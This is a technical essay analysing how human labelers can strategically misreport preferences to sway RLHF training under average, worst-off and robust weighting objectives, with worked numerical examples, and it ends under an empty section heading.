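# Strategic misreporting of preferences when AI training favours the worst-off or hedges over whose preferences count

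## How many people's judgments become one training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method for making a language model behave as people want. A developer shows people pairs of responses to the same prompt, records which one each person prefers, and trains the model to produce more of the preferred kind. People disagree, sometimes because they are inattentive and often because they hold different values, so the developer has to decide how much each person's judgments count. Some training methods give every person or group a fixed share of influence. Others protect whichever group the model serves worst, or hedge against the possibility that the developer has chosen the wrong shares. Under all of these methods, people's answers affect the model they get, so they may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

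From here on, a *labeler* is a person, or a group that counts as one participant, whose judgments go into training. A labeler's *report* is the set of preferences their submitted judgments express, whether or not the labeler actually holds them. The *policy* is the trained system's rule for choosing responses, which may be probabilistic.

### From one comparison to a policy

Suppose a labeler reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and gets a utility of 3 from A and 2 from B. The labeler will not pick A every time. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual assumption about such choices, ties the probability to the gap between the two utilities:

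$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

A gap of 1 gives a probability of about 0.73. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains the simple account of choice behind the formula. The labeler perceives each response's utility plus a random error and picks the response with the higher total. The errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but slightly lopsided.

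Training reverses this process by inferring scores from choices. The developer adjusts the scores of a reward model, a function that scores responses, until the probabilities they imply match the recorded choices as closely as possible. If the labeler picked A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap between A's and B's scores is ln(73/27), or about 1, which matches the true gap. Each choice of A raises A's score slightly and lowers B's, with a larger change when the current scores made that choice look unlikely.

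The last step turns scores into behaviour. The developer trains the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to a base model, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the solution for the idealized case in which training reaches the exact optimum:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, r is its reward, and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward responses. If the base model produces A and B equally often and A's reward is higher by 1, the trained policy picks A over B 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. Small errors in the reward can therefore cause large shifts in the policy, as Halpern and colleagues point out, and so can small distortions that a labeler introduces on purpose.

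Developers commonly pool the comparisons from many labelers and fit one reward to them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this amounts to averaging the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data, which differs from averaging their utilities. Suppose 80% of labelers prefer A by a utility gap of 1, and 20% prefer B by a gap of 5. The average utility gap is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, so B is better on average. Yet the pooled probability of choosing A is about 0.59, and the fitted reward ranks A first. The minority already picks A in fewer than 1% of its comparisons, so disliking A even more could hardly lower that figure.

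Fitting one reward to people who disagree combines their judgments, even if the developer regards it as plain statistics. A developer can instead estimate each labeler's utilities separately and combine them by an explicit rule, as *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) does for separate parties. Most of the theory of strategic reporting assumes this second approach, because it makes clear how a given report affects the result.

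### Three objectives, and what connects them

Write $u_i(\pi)$ for the utility that labeler i can expect from policy π, with k labelers in all. (The formulas below leave out the term that keeps the policy near the base model.) The *average objective* maximizes a weighted sum, with weights that the developer fixes in advance:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, u_i(\pi), \qquad w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1$$

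*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument for this form, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem shows that if a social preference obeys the axioms of expected utility and is indifferent wherever every individual is indifferent, it must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, but it does not specify the weights.

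The *worst-off objective*, also called max-min, needs no weights. It maximizes the utility of whoever has the least:

$$\max_\pi \min_i u_i(\pi)$$

Chakraborty and colleagues train language models toward this objective, with the egalitarian rule of social choice theory as their model.

The *robust objective* suits a developer who believes in weights but is unsure of them. The developer names a *weight set* $\mathcal{W}$, the range of weights considered possible, and judges each policy by its lowest weighted welfare over that range:

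$$\max_\pi \min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, u_i(\pi)$$

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, introduced an objective of this kind, written with losses in place of utilities, for models that learn from data on many people's phones. They imagine a developer whose data comes mostly from expensive phones owned by technical users, while most of the people who will use the model are not technical. Weighting people by how much data they supply would then fit the model to the wrong population. Preference data plausibly has the same problem, since the labelers a company can recruit may not resemble its users. Even a modest error in the weights may matter. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) studies a voting rule for comparing AI models and argues for a worst-case objective because the rule's outcome can change sharply when the weights of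 subpopulations shift slightly.

The average and worst-off objectives are the two extreme cases of the robust one. If $\mathcal{W}$ contains a single weight vector, there is nothing to minimise over, and the robust objective reduces to the average one. If $\mathcal{W}$ contains every possible weight vector, the inner minimum equals $\min_i u_i(\pi)$, which is the worst-off objective. This is because a weighted average can never be lower than its smallest term, and putting all the weight on the worst-off labeler makes the average equal to that term. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use this equivalence to train for the worst-served group. Their algorithm alternates between raising the weight of groups with high losses and improving the policy under the current weights.

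Between these extremes, the protection the worst-off get depends on the size of the weight set. For example, policy P might give two groups utilities of 6 and 2, while policy Q gives each group 3.5. With equal weights, P scores 4 and is chosen. If the first group's weight can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, P's lowest score is 3.6, which still beats Q's 3.5. If all weights are allowed, P's lowest score is 2, so Q is chosen. The choice changes from P to Q once the set includes weights below 0.375 for the first group. Ramesh and colleagues concede that optimising for the worst-off group may be overly conservative and lower average performance.

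Robust objectives of this form are still used, though often with weights on qualities instead of people. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) applies one while the model generates text, hedging over the relative importance of aims such as helpfulness and safety. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) applies one during training, repeatedly shifting the mix of trade-offs toward those on which the current policy does worst. When the terms of the sum are instead people's reported utilities, the people reporting them have a stake in the result.

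### When a report counts as strategic

A training method is *strategyproof* if no labeler can gain by a false report, whatever the others report. In symbols, let f be the method, which turns a full set of reports into a policy. Let $u_i$ be labeler i's true utilities, $\hat u_i$ any other report by the same labeler, and $\hat u_{-i}$ the reports of everyone else. Then f is strategyproof if

$$u_i\big(f(u_i, \hat u_{-i})\big) \ \ge\ u_i\big(f(\hat u_i, \hat u_{-i})\big) \quad \text{for all } i,\ u_i,\ \hat u_i,\ \hat u_{-i}$$

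Both sides of the inequality use the labeler's true utilities, because these determine how good the resulting policy is for the labeler, whatever they reported. The method is *approximately strategyproof* if the inequality holds after a stated small amount ε is subtracted from the right-hand side. If labels or training involve chance, both sides use expected utilities instead.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small case in which the condition fails. Two labelers have equal weight, and the policy must choose between responses a and b. The first labeler gets 0.5 from a and 0.75 from b; the second gets 0.5 from a and nothing from b. If both report truthfully, the average objective selects a, which averages 0.5 against 0.375 for b. If the first labeler instead reports a utility of 0 for a, its reported average falls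 to 0.25 and training selects b. The first labeler's true utility rises to 0.75 and the second's drops to zero. True average welfare falls from 0.5, the best achievable, to 0.375, which gives an *approximation ratio* (welfare achieved divided by the best achievable) of 0.75.

Regret is the most that anyone could gain from a false report. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe how designers of machine-learned auctions estimate it with an algorithm that searches for the most profitable lie. A weak search misses profitable lies and makes the auction look safer than it is. The same caution applies to RLHF, because a simulation that finds little to gain from lying is evidence only about the lies it tried, and regret is defined over all possible lies.

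Labels can depart from what people want for reasons other than strategic reporting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattentive labelers alongside strategic and ideologically motivated ones. Honest error was already evident in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where labelers who understood the task in much the same way and tried to be consistent still disagreed a good deal, especially over similar outputs. Such errors aren't meant to steer the result, and more data averages them out if they don't lean in one direction, whereas more data from a strategic labeler gives the developer a more precise estimate of false preferences.

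Strategic misreporting also differs from sabotage. Researchers who study corrupted feedback typically assume that an attacker controls some fraction of the data and can flip labels at will, and they look for training methods that work despite the corrupted labels. They do not consider which policy the attacker wants. A strategic labeler wants a particular policy and has no reason to lie when lying would not help to get it, so a better-designed training method can, at least in principle, make that labeler honest, whereas a saboteur has to be identified or outvoted.

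Lying needs to be distinguished from correcting noise. A labeler who clicks A by mistake and changes the answer to B has altered the data without misrepresenting anything. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid confusing the two by assuming that a strategic labeler adopts a false set of utilities and then answers every comparison as a person with those utilities would, errors included.

### Level, scale and shape

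False reports come in three kinds, which affect training objectives differently. A *level* misreport shifts all of a labeler's utilities by a constant, a *scale* misreport multiplies them, and a *shape* misreport changes how responses compare with one another. The table applies each to a labeler whose true utilities for responses A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0. The last two columns give the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the choices the labeler would then report.

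| Report | A | B | C | P(A over B) | P(B over C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Level: subtract 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Scale: multiply by 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Shape: lower B to 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Telling the kinds of lie apart takes three responses. With only two, any lie that keeps their order amounts to a change in level, scale or both, so the lie about response a in the earlier example could look like either a dislike of a or a general habit of exaggeration.

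The first two rows have identical probabilities because only gaps enter the formula. Pairwise comparisons therefore carry no information about level and cannot by themselves establish which labeler is worst off. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off has to get a zero point from elsewhere, by asking for ratings or adopting a convention. Wojtowicz and colleagues, for instance, count a labeler's welfare as the improvement over picking between the two responses at random, so a constant shift cancels out. Ratings do convey level, but people use them differently even when they are honest. *PEBS* (2026) starts from the observation that annotators differ in how they use a scale from 0 to 100. A low average rating may therefore come from a labeler who is dissatisfied, rates strictly or is lying.

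Scale does affect comparisons, because it changes how consistently a labeler chooses. A labeler who picks A nearly every time appears to have a large utility gap, whether the cause is strong feeling, unusual care or deliberate exaggeration. The developer could rescale every report to run from 0 to 1, which removes misreports of both level and scale. However, this also erases honest differences in how much people care, and it doesn't correct misreports of shape. The last row would become 1, 0, 0, whereas a truthful report would become 1, 0.67, 0.

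Under the average objective, a labeler gains nothing by misreporting their level, because this adds the same constant to every policy's score and leaves the order of the policies unchanged. Doubling their scale has the same effect on that order as doubling their weight. When a weight set replaces the fixed weights, levels also matter, because the inner minimum puts as much weight as the set allows on those who report the lowest utilities. Labelers can then gain influence by under-reporting their level, which doesn't work under fixed weights. But exaggerating how good a favoured policy would be may become less effective, because the labeler then looks well served by that policy and loses weight in its evaluation.

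Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor an existing method built on average welfare is strategyproof, and impossibility theorems from voting theory limit how far any method can combine full strategyproofness with high welfare. We should therefore expect some room for manipulation at both ends of the range. A developer who is unsure of the weights needs to know how that room changes between the two ends, and so whether guarding against wrong weights helps or hinders people who report falsely.

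## How reporting dissatisfaction buys influence under a worst-off objective

Chakraborty and colleagues introduced the worst-off objective to RLHF in 2024 with MaxMin-RLHF, which they designed for groups whose preferences a single pooled reward model would underweight. They prove a lower bound on how poorly pooling serves such a group. The bound rises as the group's preferences move away from everyone else's and as its share of the data shrinks. MaxMin-RLHF instead fits a separate reward model for each group and trains the policy for whichever group it currently serves worst.

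The method first sorts labelers into groups. It starts with rough reward models, assigns each labeler to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model to the labelers assigned to it, and repeats until the groups settle. In each round of training that follows, the developer calculates the current policy's average reward under each group's model, finds the group with the lowest average, and updates the policy to raise that group's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the base model. Group size does not affect this second stage.

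In a small experiment with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, 80% of the simulated labelers wanted film reviews with a positive tone and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 playing the labelers. For one pair of groups, the MaxMin model beat the base model in 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. A pooled model trained on equal numbers from both groups won 56% and 52%, and one trained with the first group outnumbering the second by ten to one won 55% and 45%. The test used only 50 prompts, so gaps of a few points could be noise, but the outnumbered group's drop to about 45% recurs in all three pairs of groups.

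A sentiment classifier, a preference for shorter text and GPT-4 supplied these judgments, and none of them had anything to gain from the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues observe that earlier work on worst-case utility assumes truthful feedback.

### Why it pays to look badly served

The developer uses a group's report both to calculate how well the current policy serves the group and to work out which responses to favour when the group's turn comes. A group that can lower its reported utility without changing which responses it appears to prefer gets more turns. Training then keeps moving toward those responses after the point where the turn would have passed to another group if the first had reported honestly. It stops only when another group's reported utility has fallen just as low.

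Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof with a small counterexample. Each response has two numerical features, and each labeler has two parameters, which are the weights they place on those features. A labeler's utility from a response is the sum of the two features, each multiplied by its weight. Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). Labeler 1's true parameters are (1, 0), so they care only about the first feature, and labeler 2's are (1/2, 1/2). Labeler 1 then reports (1, −1), pretending to dislike the second feature.

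| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1, true utility | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 1, reported utility | 0 | 0.75 |
| Labeler 2, true and reported utility | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lowest utility if both are truthful | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lowest utility after the false report | 0 | 0.375 |

When the reports are truthful, training selects a because its lowest utility is higher than b's. After the false report, a appears to give labeler 1 no utility, so training selects b and labeler 1's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

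Labeler 2's utility drops from 0.5 to 0.375, and labeler 2 is now the one who is actually worse off. The lowest true utility, which the objective is meant to maximize, is a quarter lower than under truthful reporting, so the lie undoes the protection that the developer chose the worst-off objective to provide. Average utility, however, rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, and a developer who maximized the average with equal weights would have picked b without any lie.

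In the proof, the policy settles on one response. If the policy can mix the two, the same lie gains labeler 1 less, because labeler 1 still admits to getting 0.75 from b, so its reported utility rises with b's share. Training raises that share until the two labelers' reported utilities are equal, at 4/7, where labeler 1's true utility is about 0.64.

Labeler 1 can go further and understate its utility from b as well as from a. If it reports (1/2, −1), its apparent utilities are −0.25 from a and 0.375 from b. It then looks worse off than labeler 2 until the policy always picks b, which gives labeler 1 the full 0.75. Under a worst-off objective, a labeler can therefore gain by understating its utility even from the response it wants.

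### Two groups that want opposite things

An invented example with simpler numbers shows how much a group can gain from each kind of lie. Group 1 gets utility 1 from response A and 0 from response B, and group 2 gets the reverse. If the policy picks A with probability p, group 1's expected utility is p and group 2's is 1 − p, so the worst-off objective sets p to 50%.

Suppose group 1 subtracts 0.5 from all its utilities, a level misreport. Its reported utility becomes p − 0.5, and training equalizes the two groups where

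$$p - 0.5 = 1 - p, \qquad p = 0.75$$

Group 1 now gets its favourite response 75% of the time. During training, it counts as the worst-served group whenever p is below 0.75, whereas if it had reported honestly, group 2 would have become the worst-served as soon as p passed 0.5. Group 2's true utility falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so the lie halves the quantity the developer set out to maximize. If group 1 subtracts 1 instead, it gets A every time.

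Group 1 can get the same result as subtracting 0.5 by dividing its utilities by 3, which is a misreport of scale. Its reported utility is then p/3, which equals 1 − p at p = 0.75. Group 1 gains by appearing to care less, because a group that gets little out of any response looks badly off whatever the policy does. Under the average objective, by contrast, a labeler gains weight by scaling up its utilities.

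The penalty for leaving the base model limits these gains, but not equally. Suppose the base model picks A and B equally often and β, the strength of training, is 1. Subtracting 0.5 then brings group 1 to 73%, almost the full 75%. Dividing by 3 brings it only to 58%, because shrinking the utilities also shrinks the reward that has to outweigh the penalty. Division reaches 75% only once β is about 3.3.

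Group 2 can lie too. If both groups subtract 0.5, the policy returns to 50%, but each could still gain by subtracting more. Once everyone reports the lowest level the developer will accept, the developer can no longer tell from the reports which groups are badly served, and it needs to know this to apply the objective.

### The zero point decides which lies work

The gains above depend on where the developer puts zero on each group's scale. One reasonable choice is the group's own best outcome. The developer then looks at each group's shortfall from that best outcome and minimizes the largest shortfall:

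$$\min_\pi \max_i \Big[ \max_{\pi'} u_i(\pi') - u_i(\pi) \Big]$$

This is called *worst-case regret*. (It differs from regret in auction design, which measures the gain from a lie.) Subtracting 0.5 from all of group 1's utilities no longer helps it, because its best outcome also drops by 0.5 and the shortfall stays the same. Multiplying them by 3 does help, because it overstates what group 1 stands to lose. Group 1's shortfall becomes 3(1 − p) against group 2's p, and the two are equal at p = 0.75.

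Wojtowicz and colleagues instead set zero at the utility of picking a response at random. With that zero, neither kind of lie has any effect in the two-response example. Group 1's gain over random choice is p − 0.5 and group 2's is 0.5 − p. Both gains are zero at p = 0.5, and one is negative at any other p, however much a group stretches or shrinks its scale, so the worst-off objective always chooses p = 0.5.

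The table gives the probability of A for each combination. In the first row the developer takes the level directly from ratings.

| Where the developer puts zero | Truthful | Subtract 0.5 | Divide by 3 | Multiply by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the group's own ratings put it | 50% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| The group's worst response | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
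| The group's best response (worst-case regret) | 50% | 50% | 25% | 75% |

The lies that help a group in the second and fourth rows are opposites, so a group that misjudges the developer's convention can end up with half of what it would have got by being honest. Keeping the convention secret might therefore deter some people from lying, but this would be weak protection because developers often publish their training methods, and a group that contributes to several rounds of training can see which lies worked.

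When preferences are collected through pairwise comparisons, group 1 in the second row gets more of A by choosing it less consistently. A truthful group 1 picks A over B in 73% of comparisons. To report utilities one third as large, it picks A in only 58% of them.

### What comparisons can reveal about who is worst off

MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model to pairwise comparisons, which do not determine the zero point of the reward scale. It then ranks the groups by average reward, which depends on that zero point. So who counts as worst off may depend on how the developer initialized or normalized the reward models. In the counterexample, the linear model fixes the zero point by assuming that a response with both features at zero is worth nothing to either labeler. That assumption lets labeler 1 lower its apparent reward by misreporting a parameter.

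Even setting level aside, the usual way of collecting data reveals too little about inequality. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where each person answers a single comparison and the developer treats the answers as anonymous. It assumes, much as in the counterexample, that a person's utility comes from multiplying the features of a response by that person's parameters. One comparison per person is then enough to find the response with the highest total welfare, but not to identify the second moment of people's parameters, which describes how widely the parameters spread around zero and how they vary together. Without the second moment, no method can reliably optimize an objective that takes inequality into account.

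Halpern and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, and an egalitarian would choose the first. But if each person makes one comparison, the two responses win equally often, as they would if everyone were indifferent between them.

Asking each person the same question twice helps the developer tell a population of indifferent people from one whose members have preferences in opposite directions. If people choose by the Bradley-Terry model and make independent errors, indifferent people repeat their first answer half the time, while people with a utility gap of 1 in either direction repeat it about 61% of the time. For their own model, Ge and colleagues prove the much more general result that two comparisons per person, or one graded comparison that also records how strong the preference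 is, identify the whole distribution of parameters.

This result does not determine the level of each person's utility, which the linear model fixes by assumption. In the example from Halpern and colleagues, suppose the half who get 2 from the first response and 1 from the second actually get 12 and 11. Their comparisons stay the same, no matter how many the developer collects. But the other half, who prefer the second response, now have the lowest utility, so the worst-off objective switches to that response.

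Richer data also makes it easier for people to misreport. A group can hardly pose as badly served if the data cannot show who is. Once each person answers several comparisons, or says how strong a preference is, the developer can estimate inequality, but labelers can also distort that estimate.

### A compromise can be undersold

Rescaling every report to run from 0 to 1 removes group 1's incentive to lie in the two-response example. Adding a third response restores that incentive, because group 1 can then misreport the shape of its preferences.

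Add a compromise C to the invented example, worth 0.6 to both groups. Truthful reports lead the policy to pick C every time, which gives each group 0.6, more than the 0.5 each would get from an even mix of A and B. Now let group 1 report that C is worth only 0.5. Its highest and lowest utilities are still 1 and 0, so rescaling leaves the report as it is. Group 1 appears slightly worse served by C than group 2, and training compensates by mixing in some of group 1's favourite. If q is the probability of A, and C gets the rest, the reported utilities are equal where

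$$q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.6(1-q), \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{11}$$

Group 1's true utility rises to about 0.636 and group 2's falls to about 0.545. Minimising worst-case regret leads to the same policy, because rescaling sets every group's best outcome to 1, so a group's regret is 1 minus its utility.

Such a lie would be hard to detect. If the true utilities also run from 0 to 1, group 1 has to change only about 2% of its choices, picking A over C slightly more often and C over B slightly less often. Even a developer who measured those rates precisely would have no honest report to compare them with.

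Group 1 can go further, but only up to a point. The table shows the results as it marks C down.

| Group 1's report for C | Resulting policy | Group 1's true utility | Group 2's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (truthful) | C always | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 9% A, 91% C | 0.636 | 0.545 |
| Just above 0.4 | 17% A, 83% C | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| Below 0.4 | 50% A, 50% B | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If group 1 reports a utility below 0.4 for C, an even mix of A and B appears to serve the worse-off group better. Training then drops C, and group 1 ends up with less than honesty would have given it. The threshold is 1 minus group 2's reported utility for C. Group 1 gains most by reporting just above it, but can find that point only by knowing what group 2 reports, and a slightly lower report would leave it worse off than honesty. If group 2 also understates its utility for C, the threshold rises and group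 1 has less room to understate its own. When both report 0.45, for instance, training drops C and each group gets 0.5, although both would have preferred C.

This danger should discourage large exaggerations more than small ones. A cautious group that believes the others are mostly honest can still exaggerate a little and expect to gain, so the developer can't rely on the threshold for protection. But the threshold does mean that the most extreme report is no longer always the best one, as it was when groups could lie only by shifting the level.

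Moving the zero point to random choice, which kept any lie from helping in the two-response table, doesn't prevent misreporting here either. If the developer measures each group's gain over a random pick among A, B and C, reporting C as 0.5 still raises group 1 from 0.6 to about 0.624. If utilities aren't rescaled, group 1 can get the same result by dividing all its reported utilities by 3. The change worked in the two-response table because the groups were completely opposed, so no policy could beat random choice for both. Here C gives both groups a gain over random choice, and a group can get a larger share of that gain by understating how much it has received.

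### Welfare floors give extra weight to those who fall short

A developer may not want to give the worst-off complete priority. A milder approach is to maximize average welfare while guaranteeing everyone some minimum, and Wojtowicz and colleagues work out what such a guarantee does to people's weights. Write $b_i$ for the floor promised to labeler i. The policy that maximizes weighted welfare subject to all the floors also maximizes

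$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (w_i + \eta_i)\, u_i(\pi), \qquad \eta_i \ge 0, \quad \eta_i\,\big(u_i(\pi) - b_i\big) = 0$$

Under the second condition, the extra weight $\eta_i$, called a multiplier, can be positive only for a labeler whose utility is exactly at the floor, where the floor is binding. Labelers above the floor keep their original weight. The worst-off objective is a special case in which the developer sets a common floor at the highest level that everyone can reach at once.

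Wojtowicz and colleagues derive these weights for preferences that are taken as given. When training relies on reported preferences, a labeler can gain extra weight by appearing to fall below the floor. The compromise example shows how. Suppose group 1 has a weight of 0.45, group 2 has a weight of 0.55, and each group is guaranteed 0.5 on the same rescaled utilities. With truthful reports, the weighted welfare is 0.45 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.60 for C. Training selects C, which gives both groups 0.6, so neither floor binds.

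If group 1 now reports C as 0.45, it appears to fall short of its guarantee. Training must add enough of A to bring its reported utility up to 0.5, which again takes a probability of 1/11, and group 1's true utility rises to 0.636. The multiplier is 0.15, so group 1's effective weight rises from 0.45 to 0.60 and overtakes group 2's. Without the floor, the same lie would have lowered the reported welfare of C to about 0.53, so training would have selected B and group 1 would have got nothing. The floor creates the incentive to lie in this example, because no report could have got group 1 more than 0.6 under the average objective alone.

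How many people could exploit a floor depends on how many are near it. Wojtowicz and colleagues computed policies with floors from the recorded choices of 2,387 people who had compared language-model responses. The floors removed the worst outcomes but reduced average welfare, and the reduction grew as the floors tightened. Most of the loss came from a small number of people whose floors were binding. These calculations treat the recorded preferences as truthful. If people knew about the floors, those just above them could make their floors bind by misreporting slightly, while someone far above would need to misreport much more.

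The choice of floor affects which lies can succeed, as the choice of zero did. One option that Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest is to guarantee that nobody does worse than under random choice. Multiplying or dividing a report cannot tighten this guarantee, since it never turns a gain into a loss. Nor can it tighten a floor that limits each person's loss to a fixed fraction of the most they could gain. With either floor, misreporting scale can still influence the average that the developer maximizes within the floors.

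People can exploit even these floors by misreporting the shape of their preferences. Suppose that, relative to random choice, a person loses 1 from how a model handles one topic and gains 1.5 from how it handles another. They are 0.5 above the floor. If they report the gain as only 0.5, they appear to be 0.5 below it. The second topic already goes entirely their way, so the developer can bring them back to the floor only by having the model side with them on the first topic a quarter of the time. Their true gain over random choice then doubles from 0.5 to 1.

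## Whether a wider range of possible weights makes manipulation easier

Existing proofs cover the two ends of the range. Kleine Buening and colleagues' counterexamples show that people can manipulate both the average and the worst-off objective. For the worst-off end, *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) proves more generally that no rule with a max-min property can be strategyproof when a group votes yes or no on logically connected questions and each person wants the outcome to differ as little as possible from their own answers. No published study appears to vary the width of the weight set between these ends and measure how much people can gain by lying. In a small model that can be solved by hand, a wider set helps some lies and hinders others.

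### Robustness as a charge on inequality

Suppose a developer believes that two groups deserve equal weight, but could be wrong by up to r in either direction. Group 1's weight is then 1/2 + t and group 2's is 1/2 − t, where t lies between −r and r. The weighted welfare of a policy is

$$\left(\tfrac12 + t\right)u_1 + \left(\tfrac12 - t\right)u_2 = \frac{u_1+u_2}{2} + t\,(u_1 - u_2)$$

The lowest value comes from putting as much weight as possible on the group with the lower utility, which makes the last term −r times the gap between the groups:

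$$\min_{|t| \le r}\ \left[\frac{u_1+u_2}{2} + t\,(u_1-u_2)\right] = \frac{u_1+u_2}{2} - r\,|u_1 - u_2|$$

So robust training maximizes mean utility minus r times inequality. This is the average objective when r = 0 and the worst-off objective when r = 0.5.

The developer calculates the gap from reports, so a false report can make a fair policy appear unequal. With a larger r, training will give up more mean utility to close a gap that doesn't exist.

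### The same lie at different widths

Let the policy be a number x between 0 and 1, such as how cautious a model is when it answers medical questions. Group 1 wants x = 0 and group 2 wants x = 1. Their losses are x² and (1 − x)², so each group minds a large departure from its ideal much more than a small one. Training minimizes the mean loss plus r times the gap between the two groups' losses. If both groups are truthful, x = 0.5 gives the lowest mean loss and no gap, so training selects it at every r. Each group's loss is then 0.25.

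Now suppose group 1 adds a constant c to its reported loss, a level misreport. As long as it looks worse off than group 2, it has a weight of 1/2 + r, and the policy that minimizes the weighted loss is x = 1/2 − r. Training moves toward that point but stops sooner if the two reported losses become equal, which happens at x = (1 − c)/2. The result is

$$x = \max\left(\tfrac12 - r,\ \tfrac{1-c}{2}\right)$$

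The lie therefore moves the policy by at most r. At r = 0 it has no effect. At r = 0.1, adding 0.2 moves x to 0.4, and adding more gains nothing. At r = 0.5, adding 1 moves x to 0. Group 2's true loss grows faster than the average. With the largest useful lie, the average true loss rises by r², from 0.25 to 0.26 at r = 0.1, while group 2's rises from 0.25 to 0.36. At r = 0.5, the average true loss is 0.5 and group 2's is 1.

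A scale misreport, by contrast, shifts the result less under the worst-off objective than under the average objective. If group 1 multiplies its loss by 4, the average objective minimizes 4x² + (1 − x)² and selects x = 0.2. The worst-off objective selects x = 1/3, where 4x² equals (1 − x)². Below 1/3, even group 1's exaggerated loss is smaller than group 2's honest one, so the extra weight goes to group 2. Group 1 can still bring x as close to 0 as it likes, but it has to exaggerate much more. To reach x = 0.1, it must multiply its loss by 81 under the worst-off objective, compared with 9 under the average objective.

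The table gives the policy that each lie produces. Lower is better for group 1, and honesty would give it 0.50 in every row.

| r | Range of group 1's weight | Add 1 to the loss | Multiply the loss by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 only | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 1/6 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

Whether a wider set of possible weights makes manipulation easier therefore depends on which misreports still have an effect after the developer processes the ratings. If the developer measures each group's loss from its best outcome, misreports of level cancel out and a wider set makes exaggeration less effective. If the developer equalizes the spread of each group's ratings but accepts their level as reported, misreports of scale cancel out and a wider set gives group 1 more to gain from misreporting.

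If every loss is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, groups can misreport only the shape of their loss, and in this example the width of the weight range doesn't affect the most damaging misreport. Suppose group 1 reports a loss of 0 for any x up to 0.1 and a loss of 1 for any higher x. At x = 0.1, group 1's reported loss is 0 and group 2's is 0.81. At any higher x, the increase in group 1's reported loss outweighs any reduction in group 2's. Training therefore selects x = 0.1 at every r from 0 to 0.5. A developer can rule out such abrupt preferences by fitting a reward model that allows only gradual changes, but the model would then also misrepresent an honest group with a real threshold.

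### What the example takes for granted

The scale result depends on measuring losses from each group's ideal. Suppose the developer instead uses utilities of 1 − x² and 1 − (1 − x)², which are zero at each group's worst outcome. The preferences are the same, and truthful reports still give x = 0.5. But when group 1 multiplies its utility by 4, it looks well served, so weight shifts to group 2 if the weight set is wide. The policy is 0.20 at r = 0, 0.27 at r = 0.1, 0.50 at r = 0.3 and 0.87 at r = 0.5. Exaggeration therefore helps group 1 when r is below 0.3 and hurts it when r is above 0.3.

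The level result depends on how much the groups value a compromise. In the previous section's two-response example, where one group gets utility p and the other 1 − p, mean utility is 0.5 whatever p is. Training can therefore close an apparent gap without lowering mean utility, so even a tiny penalty on inequality is enough to make it do so. Subtracting 0.5 from group 1's utilities raises p from 0.5 to 0.75 at both r = 0.01 and r = 0.5.

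With a penalty for leaving the base model, the width of the weight set again affects how far a lie moves the policy. If the base model picks each response equally often and β is 1, the same lie raises p to 55% at r = 0.1 and 73% at r = 0.5. A narrow weight set is therefore a better defence when the compromise itself or the penalty also limits how far the policy can move.

### One group among many

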